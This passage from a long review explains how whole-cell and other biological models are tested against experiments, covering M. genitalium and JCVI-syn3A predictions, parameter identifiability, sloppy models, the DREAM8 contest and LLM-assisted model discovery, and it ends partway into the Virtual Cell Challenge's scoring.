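0.98²⁸ ≈ 0.57

or about 57%. For a 95% chance that all 28 are right, each module would need to be right with a probability of about 99.8%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because modules often share data, software and authors. The chance that all 28 modules are right would be 98% if they were always wrong together, and 44% (1 − 28 × 0.02) if no two were ever wrong at the same time. An LLM that writes all the modules could repeat one misunderstanding in many of them. The chance that the whole model is right would then be higher than the 57% for independent errors, but any errors would be harder to find, because the faulty modules might be consistent with each other.

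Calibration also links the modules, because a wrong value in one may compensate for a wrong value in another. Replacing one module with a more accurate version could then make the whole model less accurate.

The 57% chance that all 28 modules are right also doesn't account for errors in the connections between them. Twenty-eight modules form 378 pairs, although many pairs may hardly interact. If only 50 connections mattered, and each also had an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that every module and connection was right would fall to about 21%. Anyone who splits a long AI-written model into pieces and checks only the pieces can miss the same kind of error.

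### OpenWorm's tiers

OpenWorm is an open-science project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells. Its model covers a whole animal instead of one cell, but like a whole-cell model, it combines parts that different people build and test. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026) sets out a plan to test the model automatically whenever someone proposes a change. Some failures would block the change, and others would only produce a warning.

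| Tier | What the test compares with real worms | Required match | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electrical behaviour of single nerve cells | Within 20% | Warning |
| 2a | Which nerve cells are active together | Correlation above 0.5 | Change blocked |
| 2b | How that activity differs in worms that cannot release neuropeptides, a type of signalling molecule | Correlation above 0.3 | Change blocked, once the model includes neuropeptides |
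| 3 | Movement, such as speed and bending | Five measures, each within 15% | Change blocked |
| 4 | Effects of removing or silencing cells and genes | Right direction in at least 70% of cases | Warning at first, blocked in later phases |

In Tier 1, only about 7 of the worm's 128 types of nerve cell have recordings detailed enough for a direct comparison with the model. For the others, the plan is to check whether the simulated currents fit the ion-channel genes switched on in the cell. Gene activity is only a rough guide to how many working channels a cell has, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean the model is wrong.

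OpenWorm rejects testing movement alone because a model can move correctly when one error compensates for another. Yet a change that made the nerve cells less realistic could pass with a warning if it kept the worm's movement and overall nerve activity within the limits. Tier 4 is better at exposing compensating errors because removing a cell can upset the balance between them, but failing it will not block a change at first.

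The plan requires contributors to set the thresholds before they see the model's output, so that nobody can loosen them to let a failing model pass. The threshold for Tier 2a is fairly demanding, because separate recordings of real worms correlate with each other at only 0.6 to 0.8. The 15% allowed for movement is harder to defend. OpenWorm points out that individual worms typically vary by 15–25%, but the test uses the average over many worms, which researchers can measure much more precisely.

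Most of this system does not run yet. The plan lists its main test scripts as "to be created". The movement tests depend on software that nobody has updated since January 2020 and that does not work with Python 3.12. Even once the tests run, the project's founder will be able to approve a blocked change by giving a reason.

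## Testing whole-cell predictions by experiment

A whole-cell model can pass every test of its modules and connections and still be wrong about the cell. The most direct way to check is to use the model to predict the result of an experiment and then run the experiment. Biologists have done this with *M. genitalium* and with JCVI-syn3A, a laboratory-made bacterium. They learned the most from predictions that failed, because some of the failures led them to a particular enzyme or assumption.

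### What could prove such a model wrong

A model with thousands of adjustable values can match almost any single number. If the simulated cells divide too slowly, a modeller can speed up the ribosomes or one of many enzymes until the doubling time matches the measured one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the underlying problem in 1906. An experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which.

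Modellers have less freedom to fit a model to the data when one set of parameter values has to match many results. A change that corrects the predicted growth of one mutant may spoil the match for normal cells. If a prediction follows from the model's structure alone, modellers cannot alter it by choosing different values.

Random events in *M. genitalium* simulations make some predictions harder to refute, because the same mutant can live in one run and die in the next. *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* describes simulations that removed each of 359 protein-coding genes in turn, with ten runs per gene. For 41 of the genes, the cell divided in some runs but not in others. The model's prediction for such a gene is a probability, so a single surviving cell cannot refute it.

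When a prediction fails, a parameter may have the wrong value, a reaction may be missing, the code may contain a mistake, or the measurement may be wrong. Running the model with shorter time steps can expose some mistakes in the code, and measuring growth in a second way can expose a bad measurement. Distinguishing a wrong parameter value from a missing reaction usually takes a new experiment.

### Gene disruptions in *M. genitalium*

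Karr and colleagues simulated the disruption of every gene in their 2012 model, running each mutant at least five times. The model predicted that 284 genes are essential and 117 are not. Its predictions agreed with earlier laboratory results 79% of the time.

This is about the score one would get by calling every gene essential. Panikov puts the number of essential genes at 382, and *Multi-scale models of whole cells* gives a total of about 480 protein-coding genes, so that guess would be right about 80% of the time, although the exact baseline depends on which genes the comparison included. The model still contains some information that this guess lacks. Karr and colleagues calculated that a match as good as theirs would arise by chance less than once in ten million times.

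Some simulated mutants grew almost normally at first because they still had proteins from before the gene was disrupted. These proteins took more than one generation to fall to a lethal level. An experiment that ended too early would make the disrupted gene look non-essential, as leftover vitamins did in the *E. coli* experiments.

The team then measured the growth of 12 mutants. All 12 lived, although the model had predicted that two would die. Its predicted growth rates agreed with the measurements for eight of the 12.

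One of the model's two wrong predictions of death concerned *lpdA*, a gene for part of an enzyme complex that processes the products of sugar breakdown. An earlier experiment had shown that cells can live without the gene. The team's usual test, which uses a dye that changes colour as cells produce acid, showed no growth and so seemed to support the model. But a second method showed that the mutant grew slowly, which the dye test had missed.

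Karr and colleagues suspected that another protein could do the missing protein's job, though less well. They searched the genome and found that Nox resembles the missing protein most closely. Its gene is also next to other genes for the same enzyme complex. When they let Nox carry out the reaction in the model at about 5% of its top speed, the model matched the growth of both the mutant and normal cells. However, they had chosen that speed to fit the growth rates and did not test whether Nox can carry out the reaction, so its role is still only a plausible hypothesis.

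### From growth rates to enzyme speeds

Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues (2013), in *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, took this approach further and tested their repairs in the laboratory. They compared simulated and measured growth rates for all 86 mutants whose growth rate they could measure. The two rates differed significantly for 18 mutants, but by less than 20% for four of those. If those four count as matches, the model was right for 72 of the 86, or 84%.

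Sanghvi and colleagues point out that a much simpler rule, which assumes that every surviving mutant grows as fast as normal cells, does better and would have been right for 94% of the strains. But this rule cannot explain why a mutant grows slowly, so the team concentrated on the 14 remaining mismatches.

Five of these involved metabolic genes, two involved gene expression, three involved the packing of the chromosome, and four involved genes with little or no known function. Only three led to predictions that the team could test with established methods. These were the mismatches for the metabolic genes *thyA*, *deoD* and *MG_039*. The team worked through them in four steps:

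1. **Find a backup enzyme.** The metabolism module uses linear programming, which also shows which reactions are holding back growth. In the *thyA* mutant, only two reactions held back growth that did not do so in normal cells, and the enzyme Tdk carries out both. Tdk can also make the DNA building block that the mutant lacks. The same method led to the enzyme Pdp for *deoD*, but it found nothing for *MG_039*. For that mutant, the team limited reactions in the model and looked for one that slowed the mutant much more than normal cells. This pointed to the enzyme GlpK.
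2. **Find a speed that fits.** The team varied each backup enzyme's k_cat, the number of molecules one enzyme can convert per second. They looked for values that brought the mutant's growth close to the measured rate while changing normal growth as little as possible. "Close" meant within about 20% of the normal growth rate.
3. **Measure the speed.** They put the *M. genitalium* genes for the three enzymes into *E. coli*, purified the enzymes and measured how fast they worked.
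4. **Rerun the model.** They entered the measured speeds and checked the mutants and normal cells again.

The predictions and measurements were ranges, but the team had to enter a single value for each in the model:

| Disrupted gene | Backup enzyme | k_cat inferred from growth (per second) | k_cat from enzyme measurements (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *thyA* | Tdk | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| *deoD* | Pdp | 0.5 | 78.1 |
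| *MG_039* | GlpK | 0.46 | 0.80 |

The first two steps are only calibration, and the enzyme measurements test the predictions. The measurements agreed with the predicted ranges and differed by a factor of 10 to 10,000 from the model's original values, which had come from other organisms.

Some of the three predictions were harder to meet than others. The Tdk prediction could have failed in either direction, because too high a speed would let the mutant grow too fast and too low a speed would slow normal cells as well. The predicted range for Pdp had no upper limit, so 78.1 counts as agreement even though the team had entered 0.5. Karr and colleagues had also noted in 2012 that the new values for Tdk and Pdp resembled measurements from close relatives of *M. genitalium*. Always borrowing values from the closest relative might have produced similar numbers without a whole-cell model.

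With the measured speeds, the model predicted the three mutants better and did no worse on the others. But for *MG_039*, the speed inferred from growth worked better than the measured one, so something else in the model is probably wrong. Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that real cells may contain too little glycerol for GlpK to work at full speed, or that a different enzyme limits growth. They would have missed this problem if they had stopped at the value that fitted.

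When the team used flux balance analysis on its own, it predicted either no growth or nearly normal growth for every mutant and did not identify the backup enzymes. The whole-cell model could predict intermediate growth because it limits the speed of 63% of its enzyme-catalysed reactions according to how much of each enzyme the rest of the simulated cell has made.

*Understanding Metabolic Flux Behaviour in Whole-Cell Model Output* says that the *M. genitalium* model is so complex that it "has to be treated as a black box". Sanghvi and colleagues found GlpK by changing the model's inputs and observing the result, a method that would also work on a black box. But they needed a named enzyme for the next step, which was to measure its speed in the lab. That measurement can't be made on a neural network weight. Scientists could use the same procedure on a mechanistic model written by an LLM.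 They could also ask the LLM to suggest repairs, as long as they then measured the proposed values independently of the growth data.

### A minimal cell with 493 genes

Researchers made JCVI-syn3A by removing genes that the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* does not need in the laboratory. The resulting cell has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins, and its population doubles about every 105 minutes. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues modelled it with more than 7,000 reactions in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022).

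The team built two versions of the model. The simpler one treats the cell as well mixed, so it does not track where molecules are. It takes about four hours to simulate a whole life cycle, and the team ran it for 207 cells. The other version follows molecules as they move through the cell in three dimensions. It took eight to ten hours on a graphics processor to simulate 20 minutes of a cell's life, so the team simulated only eight cells and stopped before the cells had grown much.

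The paper presents several agreements with experiments as support for the model. How much each one counts depends on how the team obtained it:

| Result | Simulation | Experiment | Source of the simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes at the start | 503 | 503 in an imaged cell | Put in |
| Average doubling time | 97 minutes | 105 minutes | Fitted |
| Increase in each protein over a life cycle | 1.75–2.25 times for most | About 2 times, to keep concentrations steady | Partly put in |
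| Average half-life of messenger RNA | 2.0 minutes (3D) or 3.4 minutes (well mixed) | 2 minutes in a related species | Predicted |
| Copies of the DNA's starting point for each copy of its end point | 2 at most | More than 3 | Predicted, but wrong |
| Growth with very little phosphate | Limited | No significant growth | Predicted |

The doubling time is a fitted result because Thornburg and colleagues adjusted the share of RNA polymerases that were active. Their 3D simulations gave a share of 34%, but they used 16% in the well-mixed model to bring the doubling time close to the measured one. They also cite the 34% as an agreement because it falls within the range calculated for *E. coli*, 15.5% to 36.2%. The 16% falls within that range too, so the comparison cannot show which is right.

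The average doubling time also excludes 33 simulated cells (16%) that ran out of phosphoenolpyruvate, which they need to take up glucose, and stopped growing. The team acknowledges that a real population may include such cells.

The increase in proteins is partly built into the model. The team had no direct measurements of how active each gene is, so they set each gene's activity in proportion to the measured amount of its protein. A cell that starts with more of a protein therefore also makes more of it, which helps all the proteins double at a similar rate.

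The team also changed some measured amounts. Their starting cell, based on imaging and protein counts, contained only 227 molecules of aldolase, an enzyme that helps break down glucose. They raised this to 775, based on *E. coli*, because with the lower number they had to use reaction rates that conflicted with the reaction's known energy change. They also increased the amount of the enzyme made by *cdsA*, the gene that had caused problems in the *E. coli* model of Macklin and colleagues. A laboratory test had supported that correction in *E. coli*. For JCVI-syn3A, the team argued that protein counts often miss enzymes embedded in the membrane, which is plausible but less direct evidence.

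### A prediction that no parameter could save

The clearest refutation in the 2022 study is of a prediction about DNA. A bacterium copies its circular chromosome from a starting point, the origin, to an end point, the terminus. A cell halfway through copying has two origins and one terminus. If it starts a second round before finishing the first, it can have four origins and one terminus.

Thornburg and colleagues had written the model so that a second round of DNA replication could begin only after the first had finished, so the ratio of origins to termini could never exceed two. In growing cells, they measured an average above three. No choice of reaction rates could have produced that average in the model, so either the model's rules or the measurement had to be wrong. The team blamed the rule about when replication can begin and the fact that every simulation started with a single chromosome.

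The phosphate prediction was more successful. In the model, phosphate limited growth if its concentration in the medium fell below about one millimole per litre, and the cells did not grow significantly when the researchers tried a low-phosphate medium. This agreement did not come from fitting the doubling time. However, phosphate also helps control acidity, and the researchers were testing a different buffer at the time, so the cells could have failed to grow for another reason. Adding phosphate back while keeping the new buffer would help separate the two explanations.

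Another prediction was still untested in 2022. The 33 stalled simulated cells recovered when the team gave the model the gene for glucokinase, an enzyme that JCVI-syn3A lacks. Biologists could add the gene to real cells and see whether fewer of them stop growing.

### The full life cycle in three dimensions

The 2022 model did not simulate how the cell divides. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, added division and simulated the whole life cycle of about 100 minutes in three spatial dimensions and time. They simulated 50 cells, according to the newsletter Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*. Particle News' *Researchers deliver 4D whole cell simulation* reports that simulating one cycle took six days on two graphics processors and that the average simulated division time was within about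 two minutes of the measured time.

This close match is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper describes growth in the model as "constrained by fluorescence imaging data", meaning that images of real cells helped determine how the simulated cell grows. The model's agreement with the size and shape of those cells therefore comes at least partly from the images used to build it. The doubling time depends on growth, so its agreement with experiment is not clearly independent of those images either.

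The paper also reports agreement with measured ribosome counts and protein distributions. If the simulations start from measured amounts, as they did in 2022, this agreement mainly tests whether the cell makes enough new ribosomes and proteins before it divides. Messenger RNA half-life is a better candidate for an independent test, as long as nobody adjusted the RNA breakdown rates to match it.

The new model also reproduces the ratio of origins to termini, which the 2022 model could not have matched with any parameter values. This is real progress, but the team already knew about the problem and had planned to correct it, so the match is evidence of a successful repair rather than of advance prediction. A University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign press release, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, similarly describes the whole project as one in which scientists refined their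 simulations through repeated comparisons with experiments.

The clearest new prediction is how a dividing cell shares its contents between its two daughters, and how much this varies from cell to cell. Researchers could test it by counting labelled molecules in pairs of real daughter cells. Fifty simulated cells should give a fair estimate of the average but could easily miss rare events. If one cell in a hundred failed to divide properly, the chance of seeing no such failure among 50 cells would be about 60% (0.99⁵⁰).

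### Genes of unknown function

Even in JCVI-syn3A, 87 of the 452 protein-coding genes have an unclear function. That is about one in five, compared with 38% in *E. coli*. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* counts 30 essential genes whose function is unclear.

A whole-cell model can include such a gene without giving its protein a function. The 2022 model copies all 493 genes into RNA and makes all 452 proteins, which uses the simulated cell's energy and materials. If the protein has no function in the model, deleting its gene can only save those resources. A real cell without that gene would die, so the model would get the effect of the deletion wrong even if all of its reactions were correct.

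The *M. genitalium* model has a similar gap. It represents the functions of 401 of the 525 genes, so it cannot predict what happens when one of the other 124 stops working.

Sometimes a model needs a reaction for which no gene is known. JCVI-syn3A has lost the gene for an enzyme that converts NADH, a molecule that carries electrons, back into NAD. When Thornburg and colleagues removed the reaction from their 2022 model, the two molecules went out of balance. They put the reaction back, assumed that one of the unknown proteins carries it out, and gave this protein a default count of ten molecules.

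Assuming that the extra reaction exists could lead biologists to the function of an unknown gene, but it could also hide an error elsewhere. The model needs the reaction because the team assumed that the cell releases some of its pyruvate, a product of glucose breakdown. Converting all of the pyruvate into lactate instead would restore the balance. Measuring how much pyruvate real cells release would test the team's assumption, but finding the protein would be stronger evidence that the reaction exists.

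The essential-gene predictions of the metabolic model behind this work give some idea of how much is missing. They had a Matthews correlation of 0.59 with experiments. The model predicted that 79% of its genes were essential, while in real cells 92% were either essential or important for normal growth. The real cell therefore has fewer ways to compensate for a lost gene than the model does.

### The case for whole-cell models, and the doubts

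Whole-cell models are most useful when there are far more unknown values than biologists can measure. Sanghvi and colleagues used the *M. genitalium* model to identify three enzymes whose speeds were badly wrong in the model, and to choose experiments that could correct them. Karr and colleagues also hope that such models will help engineers design new microbes. *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* describes a first attempt, which uses the *M. genitalium* model to look for smaller sets of genes that could still support a dividing cell.

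The main reason for doubt is that the models have passed few independent tests. Sanghvi and colleagues call their results encouraging but stress that they validated only three predictions. They could test only mismatches for which suitable methods existed, so the three successes do not come from a random sample of the model's errors. The model also predicted overall growth less accurately than the assumption that all surviving mutants grow normally.

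Much of the data also came from other species. Karr and colleagues explained that *M. genitalium* is hard to study because it resists most antibiotics, is very small and has no growth medium whose ingredients are all known. They concluded that a thorough test would need an organism that is easier to study, such as *E. coli*. JCVI-syn3A avoids some of these problems, but most of the reaction rates in the 2022 model still came from related organisms, and its starting concentrations were scaled mainly from *E. coli*.

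The press release *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* states that the 2026 simulation "recapitulated how every molecule within that cell behaved". No experiment has followed every molecule in a living cell, so researchers can check only a small part of the simulation's output. The agreements with experiment listed in the paper's abstract are all for unmodified cells. A harder test would be to publish growth predictions for many JCVI-syn3A mutants before measuring their growth.

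The computing time required makes this difficult. Running ten simulations for each of the 493 genes, at six days per simulation on two graphics processors, would take about 160 years of processor time. The same number of runs with the well-mixed model from 2022 would take a little over two years of processor time, so researchers could use it to choose a few informative mutants to simulate in the 3D model.

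## Why different mechanisms can fit the same data

Suppose a cell makes a protein at a constant rate k and breaks down a fixed share d of it per unit of time. The amount of protein, x, then changes at the rate

dx/dt = k − d·x

If a cell makes a protein at a constant rate k and breaks it down at rate dx, the amount x settles at k/d, where production and breakdown balance. The protein settles at 10 whether k = 10 and d = 1 or k = 100 and d = 10, although the cell makes and destroys it ten times as fast in the second case. Measuring the settled level more precisely cannot separate the two cases, because the level depends only on the ratio k/d.

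Stopping production distinguishes the two cases, because the protein then decays with a half-life of ln 2/d, which is 0.69 time units in the first case and 0.069 in the second. Macklin and colleagues used the same approach on the *cdsA* enzyme in *E. coli*.

A set of parameters or a mechanism is identifiable if the available data can single it out. Here k and d are *structurally* non-identifiable from the settled level, since infinitely many pairs would fit even perfect measurements. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) points out that more data of the same kind cannot fix this. A parameter is *practically* non-identifiable if perfect data would determine it but the actual data are too few or too noisy.

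For example, suppose the cell starts with no protein and a biologist takes the first measurement at time 5. The level is 9.93 if d = 1 and 10.00 if d = 10, which a measurement with a 5% error cannot distinguish. If k = 1 and d = 0.1, the level is only 3.9. The data therefore give d a lower limit but no upper one. The range that Sanghvi and colleagues inferred for the speed of Pdp also had no upper limit.

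### Unknown values and unknown mechanisms

Sometimes the structure of a model, meaning which substances affect each other and how, is uncertain too. *Network topology and parameter estimation* describes how DREAM, a series of open contests in computational biology, set separate tasks for estimating parameters and finding structure. In one, teams received a complete network of nine genes and had to estimate its parameter values. In the other, they received a network of 11 genes and had to find three missing links.

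A wrong structure can fit just as well as wrong values. Suppose the protein boosts its own production, so that the cell makes it at the rate 10 + 2x and breaks it down with d = 3. Then

dx/dt = 10 + 2x − 3x = 10 − x

This is the same equation as for k = 10 and d = 1. The two models give identical curves from every starting level, but only one contains a feedback loop.

Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, prove a general version of this result. In a hybrid model, modellers write down the part of an equation they know and let a neural network learn the rest from data. If the network learns how production depends on x, and the breakdown rate d is also unknown, then every value of d fits perfect data equally well, because the learned production function can compensate for any change in d. The hybrid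 model is therefore equivalent to one in which a network learns the whole equation, even though its breakdown term looks like biological knowledge.

Other equations in a model can remove the ambiguity. Loman and colleagues also analyse a model in which two substances activate each other and break down at the same unknown rate. Perfect measurements of just one substance can determine both the breakdown rate and the unknown function.

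### Profile likelihood

For models with many parameters, it is rarely obvious which ones the data determine. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, proposed finding out with the profile likelihood, which examines one parameter at a time:

1. Fit all the parameters and record the misfit χ². This is the sum, over all data points, of ((measured − predicted) / measurement error)².
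2. Move one parameter to a slightly different value, hold it there and refit all the others. Record the new misfit.
3. Repeat this for higher and lower values, and plot the misfit against the parameter.
4. Check where the curve rises more than a set amount above its lowest point. For a 95% confidence interval on a single parameter, that amount is 3.84.

If the curve crosses the threshold on both sides, the crossing points are the limits of the confidence interval. If it has a lowest point but stays below the threshold on one side, the parameter is practically non-identifiable. If it is completely flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. In the protein example, refitting with d fixed at 2 gives k = 20, which fits the settled level as well as before, so the curve for d is flat.

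Raue and colleagues applied the method to a model of STAT, a protein that carries a signal from a receptor into the cell's nucleus. The model has seven parameters, and the data covered two quantities, both in arbitrary units. Four parameters had flat curves, and the refits showed that a change in one could be offset by changes in the others, because none of the data gave an absolute concentration. The data set a lower limit on the rate at which STAT enters the nucleus, but no upper limit. A common shortcut, estimating uncertainty only from the curvature at the best fit, would have given an upper limit about four times the best estimate.

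The refits can also help in choosing what to measure next. Along the curve for nuclear entry, the predictions for paired and unpaired STAT moved strongly in opposite directions while the measured quantities hardly changed. The team therefore proposed measuring the proportion of paired STAT. When they added invented values for this proportion and the starting concentration, the entry rate gained an upper limit and all the structural problems disappeared. One of the four parameters was still practically non-identifiable.

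Each curve took about a minute to compute. One simulation of the whole-cell model of *M. genitalium* takes a day, so a curve with 20 points and 100 simulations per refit would take over five years of processor time.

### Sloppy models

A model with poorly determined parameters can still make good predictions. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) discusses a model of growth-factor signalling whose 48 parameters an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points. The 95% confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model gave a precise prediction of how the activity of one protein, ERK, would change over time if a drug blocked part of the network. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions.

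Different mechanisms can fit the same data because a model's behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters, called stiff, and hardly at all on many others, called sloppy. Fitting the model to data determines the stiff combinations but barely constrains the sloppy ones. Gutenkunst and colleagues found this pattern in all 17 systems biology models they examined. In 16 of them, the sloppiest combination could change at least about 1,000 times as much as the stiffest for the same effect on behaviour.

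Measuring the parameters one by one is inefficient. To predict ERK activity well, biologists would have to measure all 24 relevant parameters to within 25%. If they measured 23 but knew the last only to within a thousandfold range, the prediction would probably be useless. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore advise modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameter values.

Whether that advice is sound depends on what the model is for. The ratio k/d is enough to predict the level at which a protein settles, but not how fast the protein disappears when production stops. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model can fit and predict well, for instance if it represents two parallel pathways in the cell as one. Such a model would probably fail to predict the effect of deleting a gene in one of the two pathways.

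White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that a model may no longer fit after an experiment chosen to estimate its parameters more precisely, because the experiment may depend on details the modeller left out. This failure is useful for checking the mechanism, even if it is a setback for someone who only wants parameter values. In *Sloppiness*, Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala (2023) list critical questions that are still unanswered.

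### A contest to recover hidden parameters

*Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports the results of a 2013 test of how well researchers could estimate parameters of the *M. genitalium* whole-cell model. The DREAM organisers changed 15 parameters until the simulated cell took 33% longer to double. They then gave the teams a list of 30 parameters, the 15 they had changed and 15 they had not, and asked for all 30 values.

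Every team received eight sets of simulated data on the altered cell, including its growth, RNA, proteins and reaction rates. Teams could also obtain up to 50 of 480 further data sets, each showing the effect of doubling or halving one of the 30 parameters. Only two of the nine teams that submitted solutions obtained any of these. Most instead used their computing time to average many simulations, because random variation made single runs hard to compare with the data.

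The computing service that ran the contest's simulations also leaked how far teams' parameters were from the true values, which nobody would know in real research. The four teams that used this information took the top four places.

| Team | Used the leaked distances | Parameter error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | Yes | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.052 |
| New Dream | Yes | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.023 |
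| Whole-Sale Modelers | No | 0.0036 | 0.111 |
| CU | No | 0.0036 | 0.688 |

Whole-Sale Modelers, the best team that did not use the leak, had about a sixth of CU's prediction error but no better parameter values. The team got the direction of change right for 12 of the 15 altered parameters. Guessing "lower" every time would have scored higher, because the organisers had lowered 13 of them.

The conditions were favourable because the teams knew the model's structure, had to estimate only 2% of its parameters, and worked with data free of measurement error. The organisers had also chosen parameters that the data should determine. For example, one type of data gave the amount of each RNA, which depends on its production rate and half-life together, just as x depends on k/d. A second type showed how often the cell copied each gene, so a team that used both could separate the production rate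 from the half-life.

### Choosing an experiment on which models disagree

If several models fit, the most useful experiment is one for which they predict clearly different results. The three models of the protein all settle at 10:

| Experiment | k = 10, d = 1 | k = 100, d = 10 | Self-boosting, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the level settles | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Start from zero, measure at time 0.3 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
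| Double the breakdown rate, wait until the level settles | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stop production, measure 0.3 time units later | 7.4 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

Only the last experiment separates all three, and only if the measurement is taken late enough, because after 0.01 time units all three levels would still be above 9. The experiment must also change only what the modeller assumes it changes. A drug that stops all protein production, for example, also stops the cell from replacing the enzymes that break the protein down.

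*LLM-ACES*, which describes a system that searches for equations with an LLM's help, explains that a large disagreement between two models is valuable because at least one of them must miss the true result, whatever it is, by at least half the gap between their predictions. For predictions of 7.4 and 4.1, the gap is 3.3, so at least one model must be off by at least 1.65. A measurement accurate to within 1 will therefore rule out at least one model, and perhaps both.

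The system simulates its candidate equations from many starting points and runs the next experiment near the one where their predictions differ most. In a test on 30 systems, it recovered the correct form of the equations for 26, compared with 23 when it chose starting points at random. Across the full benchmarks, the paper reports success rates of up to 70.8% and 69.5%. These are higher than the figures OpenTrain AI quoted, which may come from an earlier version.

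### Why AI makes the problem bigger and the check easier

An LLM can write hundreds of candidate models in the time a biologist needs to write one, so some are likely to fit the data by chance. In the LLM-ACES experiments, one comparison method used GPT-4o-mini, an LLM from 2024, to propose 1,000 equations for each system and refine them to fit the data. On one benchmark, the method's typical error on the original curve was about 0.00000002, but it recovered none of the true equations. From a new starting point, the error rose to 3.45.

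Memorized knowledge can help an LLM choose among equations that fit the data. One LLM, Qwen3-32B, exactly recovered 17 of 63 systems when given their usual names, but only 2 when given generic labels instead. An LLM can't have memorized the equation for a newly proposed mechanism, because none has been published.

The structure of cell networks may add to the difficulty, because each substance typically interacts with only a few others. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a finding that even simple linear equations can be non-identifiable when they have few connections. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) argues that, for a very broad class of equations, identifiability depends on whether the system is chaotic. Many cell processes settle to a steady level rather than behaving chaotically, so biologists have to narrow the possibilities with prior knowledge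 or intervene in the cell.

An AI system can also check whether further experiments would help. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that does this check without an LLM. It changes each parameter slightly and records how the predictions respond. If some combination of changes has no effect, the data cannot determine those parameters separately. The program then checks whether any experiment of the permitted kind could distinguish their effects, and instructs the LLM agent to keep searching, run a better experiment of the same kind, or switch to a different kind.

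In one example, patients swallow a drug, and blood measurements cannot separate the fraction of the drug that reaches the blood from the volume it spreads through, however many oral doses the study includes. The program recommended adding an injection into a vein, as pharmacologists do, because the whole dose then reaches the blood.

An AI can find the wrong equation even when the data could determine the parameters of the right one. Shetty and Braga-Neto found that the planned data could determine the parameters in 60 of 62 benchmark systems, provided the form of the equation was known. But on a physics benchmark, they found two simulated worlds where no permitted experiment could make a distinction that the grading required. In those worlds, all 15 models that predicted motion accurately failed the test of explanation, compared with 5 of 9 such models in worlds without this problem.

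### Ensembles of models

Researchers can keep many models that fit the data, called an ensemble, instead of choosing one. They run every model on the same proposed experiment and compare the predictions. The experiment is worth doing if the predictions differ widely, while close agreement means that the remaining uncertainty hardly affects the prediction. As with growth tests, researchers can do this without reading the models.

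Gutenkunst and colleagues built their ensemble by varying the parameters of one model. LLMs make it easier to vary the mechanism as well. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) use an LLM to propose and revise whole models, and they weight each model by how well it explains the data.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) combines such an ensemble with a search for informative experiments. For enzyme reactions, the system starts with nine standard mechanisms and up to 12 proposed by an LLM. It chooses experiments for which their predictions differ, and prompts the LLM for new models when even the best one fits badly. Murphy scores the system on its predictions, not on whether it finds the true mechanism. In one test, its leading model passed even though it added factors for acidity and two other substances to the correct rate law,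 none of which affected the real rate.

Agreement within an ensemble is convincing only if the ensemble includes plausible models with different mechanisms. Thousands of versions of the protein model, all with constant production and a settled level of 10, would all predict that doubling the breakdown rate halves the level to 5. But if the protein boosts its own production, as in the third model, the level will fall to 2.5. An LLM can propose a model like that if someone asks for feedback, but it may also leave the same mechanism out of every model it writes. Using several LLMs may not solve this, since Claude and GPT proposed many of the same extra reactions when Tewari and colleagues tested them.

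## Prediction contests on hidden experimental data

The models in an ensemble can agree and still share a mistake, which only a new measurement can expose. In a prediction contest, an organiser runs new experiments, keeps the results secret and asks teams to predict them. A program scores every prediction the same way. Nobody has to read a model to score it, so a contest can test a neural network with billions of weights as easily as a list of reactions. Because the results are unpublished, an AI system cannot have memorised them.

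The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, the main contest of this kind for virtual cells. According to *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*, the challenge was inspired by CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures. The accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold first became clear at CASP.

### The 2025 contest

For the first contest, the Arc Institute silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in H1 cells, a line of human embryonic stem cells. It used CRISPR interference, which sharply reduces how much RNA a cell makes from a gene but leaves the DNA intact (Arc Institute, *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*). The institute then measured gene activity in about 300,000 single cells, roughly 1,000 for each silenced gene.

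Zhang's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025* reprints the commentary that announced the contest. Teams could train their models on results for 150 of the 300 genes. Another 50 genes were used for a live leaderboard, to which each team could submit one set of predictions a day. The last 100 genes decided the final ranking, and teams learned which genes these were only a week before the deadline. The final test had to use separate genes because the contest ran for over four months, and a team that kept adjusting its model to raise its leaderboard score was calibrating it on the 50 leaderboard genes.

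Other researchers had already silenced the same genes in at least one other type of cell, so a team could start from a known response, for example in the leukaemia cell line K562, and predict how stem cells would differ. More than 1,200 teams submitted results and over 300 made a final submission, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

### Three scores

**Mean absolute error** is the average gap between predicted and measured activity across all of the roughly 18,000 genes. Lower is better.

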